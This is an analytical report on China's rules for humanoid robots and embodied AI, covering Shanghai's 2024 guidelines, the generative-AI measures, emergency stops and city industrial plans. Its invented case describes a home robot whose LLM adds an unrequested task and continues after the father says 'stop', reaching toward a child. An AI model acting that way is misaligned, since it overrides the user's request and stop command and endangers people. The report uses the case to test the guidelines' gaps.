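# Shanghai's 2024 Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines and Chinese city policy on embodied AI

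## How Chinese rules treat AI models and robots

The Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines are thirty voluntary articles that five Shanghai bodies published on 6 July 2024. They cover how companies should design, sell, use and stop humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped machines built to work in places and with tools made for people. Humanoids are one kind of embodied intelligence (具身智能), the Chinese term for AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a body. Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou have since adopted policies on embodied intelligence, and national ministries followed in 2026. China has regulated large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind chatbots, since 2023. Because an LLM often plans what a robot does, it matters whether the rules for LLMs also apply to the robot.

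A robot usually uses separate software for planning and movement. If someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen, the LLM turns the request into steps (go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, come back) and picks a skill for each one. Other software, called the controller, then works out how far each joint must turn and how hard each motor must push, and corrects those commands many times a second to keep the robot balanced. The LLM may choose a dangerous step, or the controller may carry out a sensible one badly.

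China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads on robot policy, issued guiding opinions on humanoid robots (*人形机器人创新发展指导意见*) in November 2023. They call for a "brain" based on large AI models and a "cerebellum" that controls motion. They also call for research on end-to-end models that perceive, decide and control in one system, which merges the brain and cerebellum.

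### Which documents bind, and whom

Chinese policy on robots comes in documents of very different force. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Who can be punished under it |
|---|---|---|
| National law | The National People's Congress or its standing committee | Any person or company that breaks it |
| Ministry rule (部门规章) | One or more national ministries or agencies | The companies it covers, through warnings, suspension orders and limited fines |
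| Local regulation (地方性法规) | The people's congress of a city or province, or its standing committee | People and companies in that area, if the regulation sets a penalty or refers to one in national law |
| Action plan or implementation plan | A government or one of its departments | No company; officials answer to their superiors for the targets |
| Standard | Standards authorities | Makers and sellers, if the standard is mandatory; nobody directly, if it is only recommended |
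| Voluntary guideline | Government bodies, associations or institutes | Nobody |

Neither ministry rules nor local regulations automatically outrank the other. When they conflict, the State Council, China's cabinet, either backs the local regulation or refers the question to the standing committee of the National People's Congress. Where no higher law sets a fine, the State Council lets ministry rules set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life, health or financial security and causes actual harm.

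Most Chinese AI rules are of this middling rank. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers, describes a series of ministry rules and lesser documents issued from 2022 onward under the general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Standards add detail. The T in the GB/T number of the national standard on generative AI services, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks it as recommended. In a note to its English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far the stricter parts can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

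### The rules for language models

The central text is the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), issued with six other national bodies in 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in China a service that produces "text, pictures, audio, video and other content". Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

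Providers must train on lawfully sourced data, keep banned content out of the output, label generated pictures and video, and handle complaints. If they find illegal content, they must stop and remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to complete a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator.

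The formal penalties are modest. Under Article 21, officials first apply existing national laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the fines included in the draft. Control over market access probably matters more. Two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps linked to ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary licences, according to 解 and 赵's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

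By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that call an already filed model, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file data. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the two main drivers of tougher enforcement this year, alongside new rules for particular sectors. The most important of these sector rules for robots are the interim measures on "human-like interaction services", meaning AI companions and similar products, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that they supplement the 2023 rules rather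 than replace them. Providers must assess safety before launch and again when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must also remind people every two hours how long they have been talking, and must never offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan. In late November, the National Data Administration proposed in a document that is still a draft that AI companies which take reasonable precautions against unlawful output could face reduced liability or none, as 第一财经's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026) reported.

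### A robot's speech and a robot's movements

When a humanoid robot sold to families answers questions aloud through an LLM, it provides generated audio to a member of the public. Going by the wording of Article 2, the conversation therefore falls under the Interim Measures. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, so both the robot maker and the company behind the model could be providers.

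It is less clear whether the maker must also file. A robot that chats with one household at a time seems unlikely to have "social mobilisation capacity", though Article 17 sets no minimum number of users. If the duty applies, a maker that calls a filed model needs only to register with the local office, under the procedure in the Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice, and to show the model's name and number prominently or on the product page. The measures would probably not apply to a robot that a car factory runs for its own purposes.

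The measures are harder to apply to a robot's movements, because a step or a grasp is not text, a picture, audio or video. Most of the duties make sense only for information, since nobody can label or delete a grasp, although a lawyer could argue that motor commands count as "other content" generated by a model. The official explanation of the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, infringements of personal information rights, data security and bias as the problems that prompted them, but does not list falls or collisions.

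Article 4 provides a better argument for coverage, because it forbids those who provide or use generative AI services to endanger other people's physical or mental health. If an LLM's output made a robot pour boiling water over someone, the LLM's provider might well be in breach. But the article sets no standard that an inspector could test a robot against, such as a limit on speed or force or a requirement for a stop button.

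The 2026 measures on human-like services draw a similar line between a robot's AI service and its physical device. According to the full translation by a Japanese law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to keep up an emotional interaction. This includes a companion robot for an elderly person but not a warehouse robot that takes spoken orders, because the measures exclude work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft, which 环球网's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) reproduced, had covered "products or services", but the final text covers only services. That change probably does not exempt a companion robot's conversation, but it makes it harder to read the measures as rules for the device. For example, Article 19 requires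 the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks by voice to leave, which ends the conversation but does nothing about an arm that is already moving.

段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the division similarly in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They argue that a body does not necessarily make AI more emotionally manipulative, since a voice without a body leaves more to the imagination. They think the body adds physical danger and a sensor that is always present in someone's home. They point to MIIT's 2026 standards system for humanoids on physical danger, but on the sensor they find only the general law on personal information, with no practical guidance for a machine that monitors continuously.

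One national procedure does cover both speech and movement. Ethics review measures that ten departments issued in spring 2026 require outside experts to re-examine certain high-risk AI research. This includes research on human-machine systems that strongly affect emotions or health, and on highly autonomous decision systems used where people could get hurt. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may fall into the first group and some industrial robots into the second. The review applies to research and development and does not include an inspection of the finished machine.

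All of this depends on being able to distinguish the part of a robot that talks from the part that moves. With the end-to-end models that MIIT wants, a single network could produce both speech and gestures. The CAC would then have authority over some of that network's outputs but, on the most natural reading, not others.

### What applied to robots before July 2024

Ordinary product law covers robots, as it does any machine on sale. Under the Product Quality Law, a product must be free of unreasonable danger to people and property and must meet any mandatory safety standard. Officials can stop production of goods that fail those standards, confiscate them and fine the maker up to three times their value. For a humanoid that costs as much as a car, such a fine could quickly exceed any fine in the AI rules. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets a person injured by a defective product claim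 from either the producer or the seller without proving carelessness. It also requires warnings and recalls when a defect is discovered after sale, and allows punitive damages if a company knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone.

The Product Quality Law fits a robot's hardware better than the LLM that plans its actions. A producer is not liable if it shows that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, or that the science of the time could not have detected it. A company that updates its robot's LLM every month, and cannot predict every plan the model will make, could try both defences. In April 2026, 段 and colleagues still listed responsibility for harm from a robot's autonomous decisions as an open question.

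Two cities had also passed local AI regulations in 2022, before the national rules on generative AI existed, and neither regulation separates models from robots. 深圳市人大常委会's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), the Shenzhen regulation, defines AI as the simulation or extension of human intelligence by computers "or devices they control", which clearly covers humanoid robots. High-risk applications must be assessed in advance and carry risk warnings, while the rest need only be disclosed beforehand and tracked afterwards. Article 72 bans products that endanger physical or mental health and refers to the Civil Code and other existing laws for punishment. Companies may try out low-risk products that have no standard yet, but not in areas that involve personal safety.

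Shanghai's regulation, 上海市人大常委会's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), has a similar two-level scheme, in which listed high-risk products must pass a compliance review and all others are treated more lightly. It goes further than Shenzhen's on robots. Under Article 42, city departments must have industry bodies write standards for grading how intelligent a robot is and testing whether it is safe to use. But the regulation is softer on punishment. It bans products that endanger users or their property but sets no penalty of its own for breaking the ban, and it allows departments to list minor offences that they will not punish. Both cities left the definition of "high-risk" to later measures, so a robot maker in 2022 could not tell from either regulation which level applied to its product.

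MIIT's guiding opinions of November 2023 were the first national policy specifically for humanoids, and are mainly an industrial plan. They called for China to achieve breakthroughs in the "brain", "cerebellum" and limbs by 2025, start mass production, and raise two or three companies with global influence. By 2027, China was to have a secure supply chain and a world-class industry that was an important engine of growth. The 2025 targets include half a sentence on governance, the aim to "explore and form effective governance mechanisms and means", and the 2027 targets do not mention it.

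A short section on safety calls for robots that are safe for people and their surroundings, stronger cybersecurity, risk assessments of whole machines and their key parts, core software and algorithms, and faster work on ethics standards. It does not specify who must carry out the assessments, a deadline or a penalty for skipping them. The document encourages local governments to write targeted, workable policies suited to their own conditions, and Shanghai's guidelines followed eight months later.

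## The 2024 Shanghai guidelines, article by article

The Shanghai Law Society, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, led the drafting of the 2024 guidelines. Four other bodies signed the published text (上海市法学会, *人形机器人治理导则*, 2024): the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Standardization Technical Committee, a Shanghai court research base on the digital economy, and the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which is the only one of the five that develops robots itself.

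Shi Weidong, a vice-president of the society, presented the guidelines at the rule-of-law forum of Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in 2024. The forum's agenda (世界人工智能大会法治论坛, 2024) allotted six minutes to the presentation. A vice-president of the Supreme People's Court and a senior national prosecutor spoke at the opening, but this gave the guidelines no legal force. Under Article 30, any institution in the world that researches, makes, uses or governs humanoids may sign the guidelines, and signatories carry them out voluntarily.

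Shi said the society would keep the guidelines open for signature, publish regular updates and use the process to prepare for more formal legal documents, according to 中国电子报's *上海出台《人形机器人治理导则》* (2024). It is unclear whether anyone has signed since or whether the forum, which Article 29 puts in charge of revisions, has changed the text.

Several news reports made the guidelines sound more official than they are. The headline of Firstpost's *China publishes the first set of regulations* (2024) also mentions a pilot starting in Shanghai, but the guidelines' thirty articles contain no pilot scheme. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* calls them "governance rules", leaves the innovation centre off the list of signatories and says companies must train users. Article 18 says users should receive training but doesn't specify who should provide it.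 OODA Loop's *China's laws of robotics* (2024) describes all five signatories as industry organisations, although one is a law society and another belongs to the courts. Even the headline in 中国电子报 could suggest that the city government issued the guidelines, because it names "Shanghai" as the issuer.

### The six chapters

| Chapter | Articles | Number | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and vision | 1–5 | 5 | AI for good, human safety and dignity, people and robots developing together |
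| Basic guidelines | 6–9 | 4 | No harm to people, explainable models, social responsibility, emergency response |
| Innovative development | 10–16 | 7 | Investment, research, standards, patents, training of specialists |
| Risk management | 17–22 | 6 | Duties of companies and users, privacy, misuse, the interrupt procedure |
| Global governance | 23–28 | 6 | International cooperation, lifecycle management, safety reports, public education |
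| Supplementary provisions | 29–30 | 2 | Revision and signature |

The longest chapter promotes the industry. Its seven articles call for measures including more money, open supply chains and a worldwide campaign to find demonstration users, while six articles deal with managing risk. Some of the more practical safety provisions are in the chapter on global governance. No article defines a humanoid robot, so it is unclear whether a machine with a head, two arms and a wheeled base counts as one.

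### What the safety articles call for

Article 6 comes closest to a basic safety rule. In Chinese, it says that the design and manufacture of humanoids must not endanger (不得危害) human life, dignity or freedom. The official English version is softer, saying that design and manufacture should follow human values, "ensuring the preservation of human life, dignity, and freedom". The drafters meant a prohibition, judging by the Chinese, which is the better guide because it is their own wording. However, Article 6 does not rank the three values, so it gives designers no guidance when they conflict. For example, a care robot that holds a patient with dementia back from a busy road protects the patient's life by limiting their freedom.

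Article 7 calls for continually improving the transparency and explainability of a humanoid's AI models, so that people can understand and effectively control its decisions and behaviour. It sets no minimum level for either. An LLM can list the steps it has planned, although the reasons it gives may not match the computation that produced the plan. A neural network that controls the joints produces only motor commands, which are much harder for a person to interpret.

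Article 17 holds developers, makers, sellers and users to their respective duties under existing law and creates no new ones. The robot is not on that list, so responsibility always falls on a person or an organisation. The article also encourages setting up bodies to research ethics and review compliance. Under Article 18, users should receive training and use the robot sensibly. They must not use it to break the law, endanger public safety or violate ethical norms.

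Under Article 19, humanoids should carry out tasks according to preset rules and procedures, and must not change the goal or the method without authorisation. This suits a factory robot that repeats one weld all day better than it suits an LLM planner, which is useful when a cup isn't on its usual shelf and the robot has to try something else. On a strict reading, Article 19 forbids that change of method, but it forbids very little if the user can authorise the robot in advance to do whatever works. The article also doesn't specify who has to make sure that the robot complies.

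Article 20 calls for stronger privacy and data protection in the design, manufacture and use of humanoids, and for data processing that complies with existing law and technical standards. Article 21 calls for a system of warnings and emergency responses to stop producers and users from using humanoids for illegal activities. The English version has "unauthorized use", which is broader, since someone who uses a family member's robot without permission has probably broken no law.

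Article 22 is the most specific of the thirty. Developers should build in a risk-warning procedure and an interrupt procedure, meaning a back-end way for the developer to stop a robot that its user cannot control. The Chinese and English versions differ on when this applies. The Chinese version requires both that the robot is violating the law or ethical norms, or may be about to, and that the user cannot control this. In the English version, either the user's loss of control or a possible violation is enough. If a burglar orders a robot to climb through a window, Article 22 applies in the English version but not in the Chinese, because the burglar still controls the robot. Under the Chinese version, only the vaguer Article 21 would apply.

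Article 25 calls for lifecycle management, with safety assessment and certification during design and manufacture, regular maintenance and inspection during use, and environmentally sound disposal and recycling at the end of the robot's life. China's first platform for managing humanoids throughout their lifecycle opened in Beijing in June 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

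Article 26 promises a regular *Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report*, with channels for the public to comment and take part in oversight. It doesn't specify who will write the report or when the first edition is due, and it is unclear whether one has appeared. Article 27 calls for public education about what humanoids can do and how to use them properly, to prevent misuse and keep users from becoming emotionally dependent on them.

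### Which articles need a body?

Article 25 makes little sense for software alone, since a chatbot has no joints to service or battery to recycle. The interrupt procedure in Article 22 also depends on the robot having a body, though less obviously. Suspending a chatbot only ends the conversation, but stopping a robot can injure someone, because it is a heavy object in a person's home and may be holding a pan of hot oil.

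Articles 7, 20 and 27 would fit a chatbot almost unchanged. Chatbots run on models that are hard to explain, they collect personal data, and people become attached to them through text alone. In 2026, national regulators addressed emotional dependence in the measures on human-like interaction services, which 段 and colleagues describe as the first to make manipulation through human likeness the central risk.

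The other six articles (6, 17, 18, 19, 21 and 26) would work for either kind of product if the drafters replaced "humanoid robot" with "AI system". Even Article 19, which seems to be about physical tasks, would suit a software agent that books flights and must not change the destination. So only two of these eleven safety articles depend on the robot having a body.

The guidelines also lack most of what a safety standard normally contains. No article limits how fast a humanoid may move near people or how hard it may push, and none describes a test or sets a threshold above which a robot is too dangerous to sell. Two days before the guidelines appeared, the innovation centre launched its own humanoid, Qinglong, whose strongest joint has a peak torque of 400 newton-metres, according to 中国电子报. That is roughly enough to hold up 40 kg at the end of a one-metre arm. The guidelines provide no way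 to judge whether that much strength is acceptable in a kitchen. They also set no penalties and don't require anyone to report accidents or keep records of what a robot did.

The drafters had little to draw on. *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development* (Oitzman, 2024) points out that no official safety standard for humanoids existed in July 2024, so every buyer would have to assess the risks separately. The operator of an American warehouse described in the article kept people away from the area where the humanoid worked, which a family can't do at home.

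### An invented case

In this invented case, a father asks a 60 kg home humanoid to clear the dinner table. Its LLM detects toys on the floor and, without being asked, adds a step to tidy them up. A three-year-old is holding one of the toys. The robot leans over the child and reaches for it. The father says "stop", but the robot carries on.

Under Article 18, the father should have received training, which ought to include how to stop the robot and when to keep a child away from it. He has not misused the robot, so nothing more is expected of him under the article. Article 18 doesn't specify who is at fault if nobody offered him training, although the seller would be the obvious one to provide it.

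Under Article 19, the robot should have cleared the table and left the toys alone, or asked first. A robot cannot owe anyone a duty, so in practice the maker would have to ensure this, for example by adding a software check between the LLM and the controller. The check would compare each planned step with the request and block any unrequested step until someone approves it.

Under Article 22, the developer's warning procedure should detect that the robot is close to a child, off its task and not responding to its user, and the interrupt procedure should then stop it. The article's wording makes this harder than it should be, because reaching for a toy is not illegal and the developer would have to argue that the danger to the child violates ethical norms, perhaps citing Article 6. A back-end stop also needs a working internet connection and a very quick, probably automatic response. Article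 22 does not require a stop button on the robot itself.

It is also unclear who "the developer" is. 陈文昊, 原舒仪 and 李诗 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* that the manufacturer usually designs the body while other companies supply the model, the cloud computing and the speech software. They advise finding out who can update or stop the system remotely, and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct what the model decided and what the device then did. In the invented case, the model company might be able to shut off the LLM while only the manufacturer could halt the motors. A working stop would then require an agreement between the two companies, made long before the accident.

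### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Suppose the stop command reaches the robot while it is leaning over the child. Cutting the power and applying the brakes is often the safest way to stop a factory arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot without power will usually fall because its controller can no longer keep it balanced. A standing 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor would release roughly 500 joules in a fall, about as much as a 25 kg sack of cement dropped from two metres.

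The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on.

In a category 1 stop, the robot in the invented case could let go of the toy, step back and kneel before its motors switch off. In a category 2 stop, it would stand still and keep balancing.

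Both of these controlled stops need a working controller. If the LLM has made a bad plan but the controller works, the developer can discard the plan and let the controller bring the robot safely to rest. If the controller has failed, a controlled stop may be impossible, and the developer may need to cut the power as a last resort. Cutting the power is a poor default near people because a two-legged robot will fall. Article 22 does not distinguish between these cases, so a developer whose command dropped the robot onto the child would still have complied with it.

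Standards specifically for such machines are recent. By July 2024, the engineers' association IEEE had set up a study group, which included Oitzman, to look for gaps in the existing standards for humanoids. In 2025 a group at the International Organization for Standardization began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Because of its industrial scope, it would not directly cover a robot in a home.

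A technical committee under China's MIIT released a six-part standards system in February 2026, which China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) describes as the country's first top-level framework for the whole humanoid industry chain. The committee's vice-chair, Jiang Lei, spoke at the WAIC forum in 2024 as chief scientist of the innovation centre that signed the Shanghai guidelines.

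### Should humanoids have rules of their own?

Chinese legal scholars were already debating humanoids when the guidelines came out. In 2024, the journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学) devoted a special issue to humanoid robots and the rule of law. Two of its contributors, Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics and Wang Huawei of Peking University, hosted the session where Shi presented the guidelines.

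One argument for separate rules is that people respond differently to a machine that looks human. Yang Qingfeng, an ethicist at Fudan University, told 新民周刊 (2025) that a typical humanoid combines generative AI with a human-shaped body. It therefore has the usual problems of generative AI, such as data leaks and false statements, and the human shape may worsen them or add new ones, such as excessive dependence. Yang also warned that a household humanoid, which recognises faces and learns a family's habits, could become a mobile listening device far more powerful than any smart appliance.

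But Yang's preferred rules differ from Shanghai's. Yang wants firm values in a humanoid's basic design but also some room for it to learn without supervision, and thinks people should treat it as a "potential other" rather than purely as a tool. A robot that learns on its own will eventually change how it does a task, which Article 19 forbids without authorisation.

华劼 (2024), a legal scholar at Tongji University, takes a middle position in *人形机器人对不同类型隐私的影响及法律应对*. The article recommends moderate regulation of humanoids that use manipulative AI, a category borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and suggests special rules for settings where the risk to privacy is high. How strict the rules are would depend largely on what the AI does and where, not just on the robot's shape.

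李智 and 陈盈盈 (2025), of Shanghai University's law school, pay even less attention to shape in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理*. They define embodied agents as systems that collect data through sensors and use algorithms to decide how to act, including industrial, service and special-purpose robots. They argue that combining a machine with data collection weakens people's legal control over their personal information and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. They therefore call for algorithm impact assessments and privacy certification as conditions for entering the market. Their argument supports treating robots differently from chatbots, but gives no reason to single out humanoids.

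陈文昊, 原舒仪 and 李诗 question even the line between model and robot in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（一）* (2026), the first article in their series. They group robots with smart cars, industrial equipment and public facilities that have large models built in. In each case, data shapes the model, the model's judgement becomes a physical action, and the result of that action returns as training data. They want companies to review this loop as one system because an error can enter at any point. Courts may be moving in the same direction. Li (2026) reported in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* that Wang Jiangqiao, a judicial official at Hangzhou's intermediate court, outlined "layered liability" in June 2026 for harm caused by AI-powered robots in general.

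Rules for all embodied AI look better justified than rules for humanoids alone. A wheeled robot with one arm and the same LLM could have grabbed the same toy, and a manufacturer might escape a humanoid-only rule by leaving off the head. Emotional attachment and the need to balance set many humanoids apart, but the guidelines give attachment a single clause in Article 27 and do not mention balance. WAIC has since also adopted the broader term. In July 2026 its forum on AI standardisation began drafting global guidelines on "industrial embodied intelligence", which will cover autonomous planning and human-machine interaction, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

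## The plans of Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai, late 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, three months after signing the Shanghai guidelines, the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center released two standards with leading companies. One classifies and grades humanoids for different applications, and the other sorts embodied AI into stages of intelligence. Li Qian's *Shanghai takes national lead in humanoid robots* describes the standards as covering appearance, movement and intelligence, but mentions no safety duty for any grade. The centre also planned to train 100 humanoids at a new site to help put the standards into practice.

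A robot's intelligence grade is a poor guide to its safety, because a robot that plans more of its own steps can also go wrong in more ways. Regulators could still attach duties to the grades. With self-driving cars, for example, the level of automation determines whether a person has to watch the road. Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation called for safety tests as well as grades, but the October pair seems to cover only grading.

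The plans that Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai published in 2025 mainly aim to build an industry. Like other plans of this kind, they bind officials but not robot makers.

### Beijing's proposed safety ratings

The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, the Zhongguancun science park authority and other departments issued the first of the three plans on 28 February 2025. By 2027, Beijing aims to have at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale applications, and to mass-produce more than 10,000 robots, according to the technology news site 爱集微. At the launch, officials pointed to a 15-year government investment fund of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), which also covers AI and other future industries.

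The plan provides for open test sites and common standards for testing and validation. According to 爱集微's summary, which does not mention safety, these are meant to help companies improve products faster.

An earlier text, 北京市科学技术委员会's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, went further. It isn't labelled as a draft, but its 17 tasks match those in the commission's explanation of the consultation draft, *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*. Task 10 proposes physical test sites, including one where robots face active opposition, and a common evaluation system. The stated reason is that robots perform worse in real places than in simulation, so the tests would mainly measure performance.

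Task 13 calls for common standards to evaluate whether embodied AI for homes and elder care is safe and trustworthy, with safety ratings at several levels and on several dimensions. For example, a care robot might get separate ratings for how hard it grips and how well it protects a patient's data. The draft doesn't specify the dimensions, who would award the ratings, or whether a poor rating would keep a robot off the market.

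The same task calls for research on value alignment, which means making a robot's choices match what people want. It also encourages robots that find and plan tasks on their own. These aims can conflict, as with the robot that tidied up toys unasked. Article 19 of the Shanghai guidelines discourages such initiative, whereas Beijing's draft treats it as something to develop.

It is unclear whether the final plan kept the ratings. 王, 康 and colleagues (2025), reporting for the state broadcaster CCTV, and 中国电子报's *政策助力机器人驶上快车道* (2025) both say Beijing will explore solutions in homes and elder care, but mention neither ratings nor value alignment. The commission changed other parts of the text, for example by adding a target of 100 breakthroughs in key technologies and replacing "two or three" industrial clusters with "at least two".

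Beijing also plans to introduce robots in stages, first in research and education, then in car factories and shops, and finally in homes and elder care. This should keep most robots away from frail people in the early years, although officials based the order on how mature each setting is rather than how dangerous it is.

In August 2025, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, known as E-Town, added ten support measures of its own. It aims to be able to mass-produce 10,000 robots by the end of 2027. Under a separate programme from that February, it planned to create nearly 5 billion yuan of demand over two years for 10,000 robots, including more than 1,000 humanoids. E-Town also promised nearly 1,000 places to collect training data, including hospitals, pharmacies and hotels, according to 青云 (2025), in *到2027年,北京亦庄将能量产万台具身智能机器人*. The report mentions no safety measures and no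 rules for telling patients or guests that a robot is recording them, though the general law on personal information still applies.

Safety has a larger place in Beijing's newest plan, which the city's economy and information technology bureau issued on 11 November 2026. One of its main goals for 2028 is a safety governance system that covers a robot's whole lifecycle and involves several departments. The last of the plan's six projects, "safety governance first", covers research on the safety of the machine and its AI model, especially where people and robots work together. It also calls for a way to test and certify robots, according to 中国基金报's *利好来了，北京市重磅发布* (2026).

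The full text, 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市具身智能机器人产业高质量发展行动方案（2026—2028年）* (2026), adds a test ground where customers set the tasks and a neutral body evaluates the models. It also sets a reliability target of more than 2,000 working hours between failures, on average. At 2,000 hours, a robot working eight hours a day would fail about every 250 days. Beijing wants the capacity to build 200,000 robots a year, and that many robots would have about 800 failures a day. Most would presumably be harmless, but a failure can make a robot that has to balance fall over.

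### Shenzhen's streets as a training ground

Shenzhen's industry and science departments published their plan on 3 March 2025. By 2027, the city wants more than 1,200 companies in the sector, related industries worth at least 100 billion yuan, and 50 kinds of application worth at least 1 billion yuan each. A week earlier, it had announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Policy's *Shenzhen's policy incentives for embodied intelligence robots*. The city also planned 4.5 billion yuan in incentives, including vouchers for up to 60 percent of a company's computing costs, capped at 10 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen unveils $630 million subsidy plan to boost AI, robotics* (2025).

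Shenzhen's plan has 18 tasks. *深圳发布具身智能机器人“18条”* (何, 2025) names seven of them: core components, AI chips, dexterous hands, large models, key laboratories, innovation platforms and manufacturing capacity. None of these concerns safety. According to an August 2026 article in 中国电子报, six of the 18 tasks deal with public service platforms, which could include safety testing, but it is unclear whether the plan contains any provision on safety or ethics.

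On the same day, Shenzhen's industry bureau published a broader AI plan that covers both large models and robots. According to the news site laoyaoba, the plan supports vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, and calls for large models to become more trustworthy and reliable. The passage on robots and models doesn't define either quality.

Shenzhen already had a general policy on research ethics, 深圳市政府办公厅's *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024). It sets up an expert committee and has city departments supervise ethics reviews and investigate cases. The office that coordinates this work is in the science and technology innovation bureau, which also helped issue the robot plan, so the same bureau promotes robots and coordinates the oversight of research on them.

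Some of Shenzhen's districts have moved faster than the city. In 2025, Longgang announced what it called China's first robot street, an area in Bantian with test sites for robots on land, on water and in the air. A converted theatre would house a shop that sells, maintains and upgrades robots. Yu Xiquan, the district's party secretary, promised 10 billion yuan of government orders over three years to put more than 1,000 robots to work in city management and public services. Longgang also created a government office for AI and robotics, whose duties include finding uses for robots and supporting industry norms, according to 经济参考报's *深圳加速落地全国首个“机器人街区”* (2025).

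In December 2025, officials announced a "robot-friendly" demonstration zone in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Shenzhen to open China's first 'robot-friendly' demonstration zone* (2025), robots will train on closed sites and then in ordinary neighbourhood streets. That order is sensible, but the article doesn't mention a test that a robot must pass before it goes out among pedestrians. The reports on the street and the zone also don't mention speed limits, insurance, right of way or a person required to stay nearby with a stop button.

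Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation may fill part of this gap, because its permission to try out products that have no standard doesn't cover areas that involve personal safety. If officials counted a busy pavement as such an area, a company could not rely on that permission to train a humanoid there.

### Item 22 of Shanghai's plan

Shanghai's municipal government released its plan on 6 August 2025, according to Yang Shuhongji's *Shanghai unveils roadmap for embodied AI, targets 50b yuan industry by 2027*. It had taken effect on 28 July and runs until 27 July 2028. By 2027, Shanghai wants to attract 100 leading companies, put 100 applications into use, promote 100 leading products and raise the core industry's output above 50 billion yuan.

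The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's official translation of the *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025) lists the city's financial support in unusual detail. Research projects on key technologies can receive 30 percent of their investment, up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million). The city will pay up to 20 million yuan towards a shared service platform and up to 10 million yuan towards a project that puts robots to use. Companies can get computing vouchers worth up to 40 million yuan a year and a reward of up to 5 million yuan for selling or leasing robots.

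One of the 24 items, number 22, is devoted to safety and ethics. It commits Shanghai to setting up a framework for assessing safety risks in key applications, so that complex interactions stay within safety limits and "align with human values". The item also calls for shared governance by several kinds of organisation, public participation, and continuing evaluation, with the results used to inform the rules.

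A risk assessment for a hospital robot would have to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and decide which risks are acceptable. Item 22 leaves all of that to later work. It doesn't say whose values count when, for example, a patient wants to get out of bed and a nurse has told the robot to prevent it. It also names no responsible office, budget or deadline, so officials could do very little before the plan expires and still not clearly miss a target.

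Other items touch on safety in passing. Item 14 calls for safe solutions in assisted healthcare, and item 8 supports pilot testing before mass production. Under item 21, a company that leads work on a standard can receive up to 1 million yuan, compared with up to 50 million for a research project. The item prioritizes standards for training data, applications, and pilot testing and evaluation, so a safety standard might qualify but is not a listed priority.

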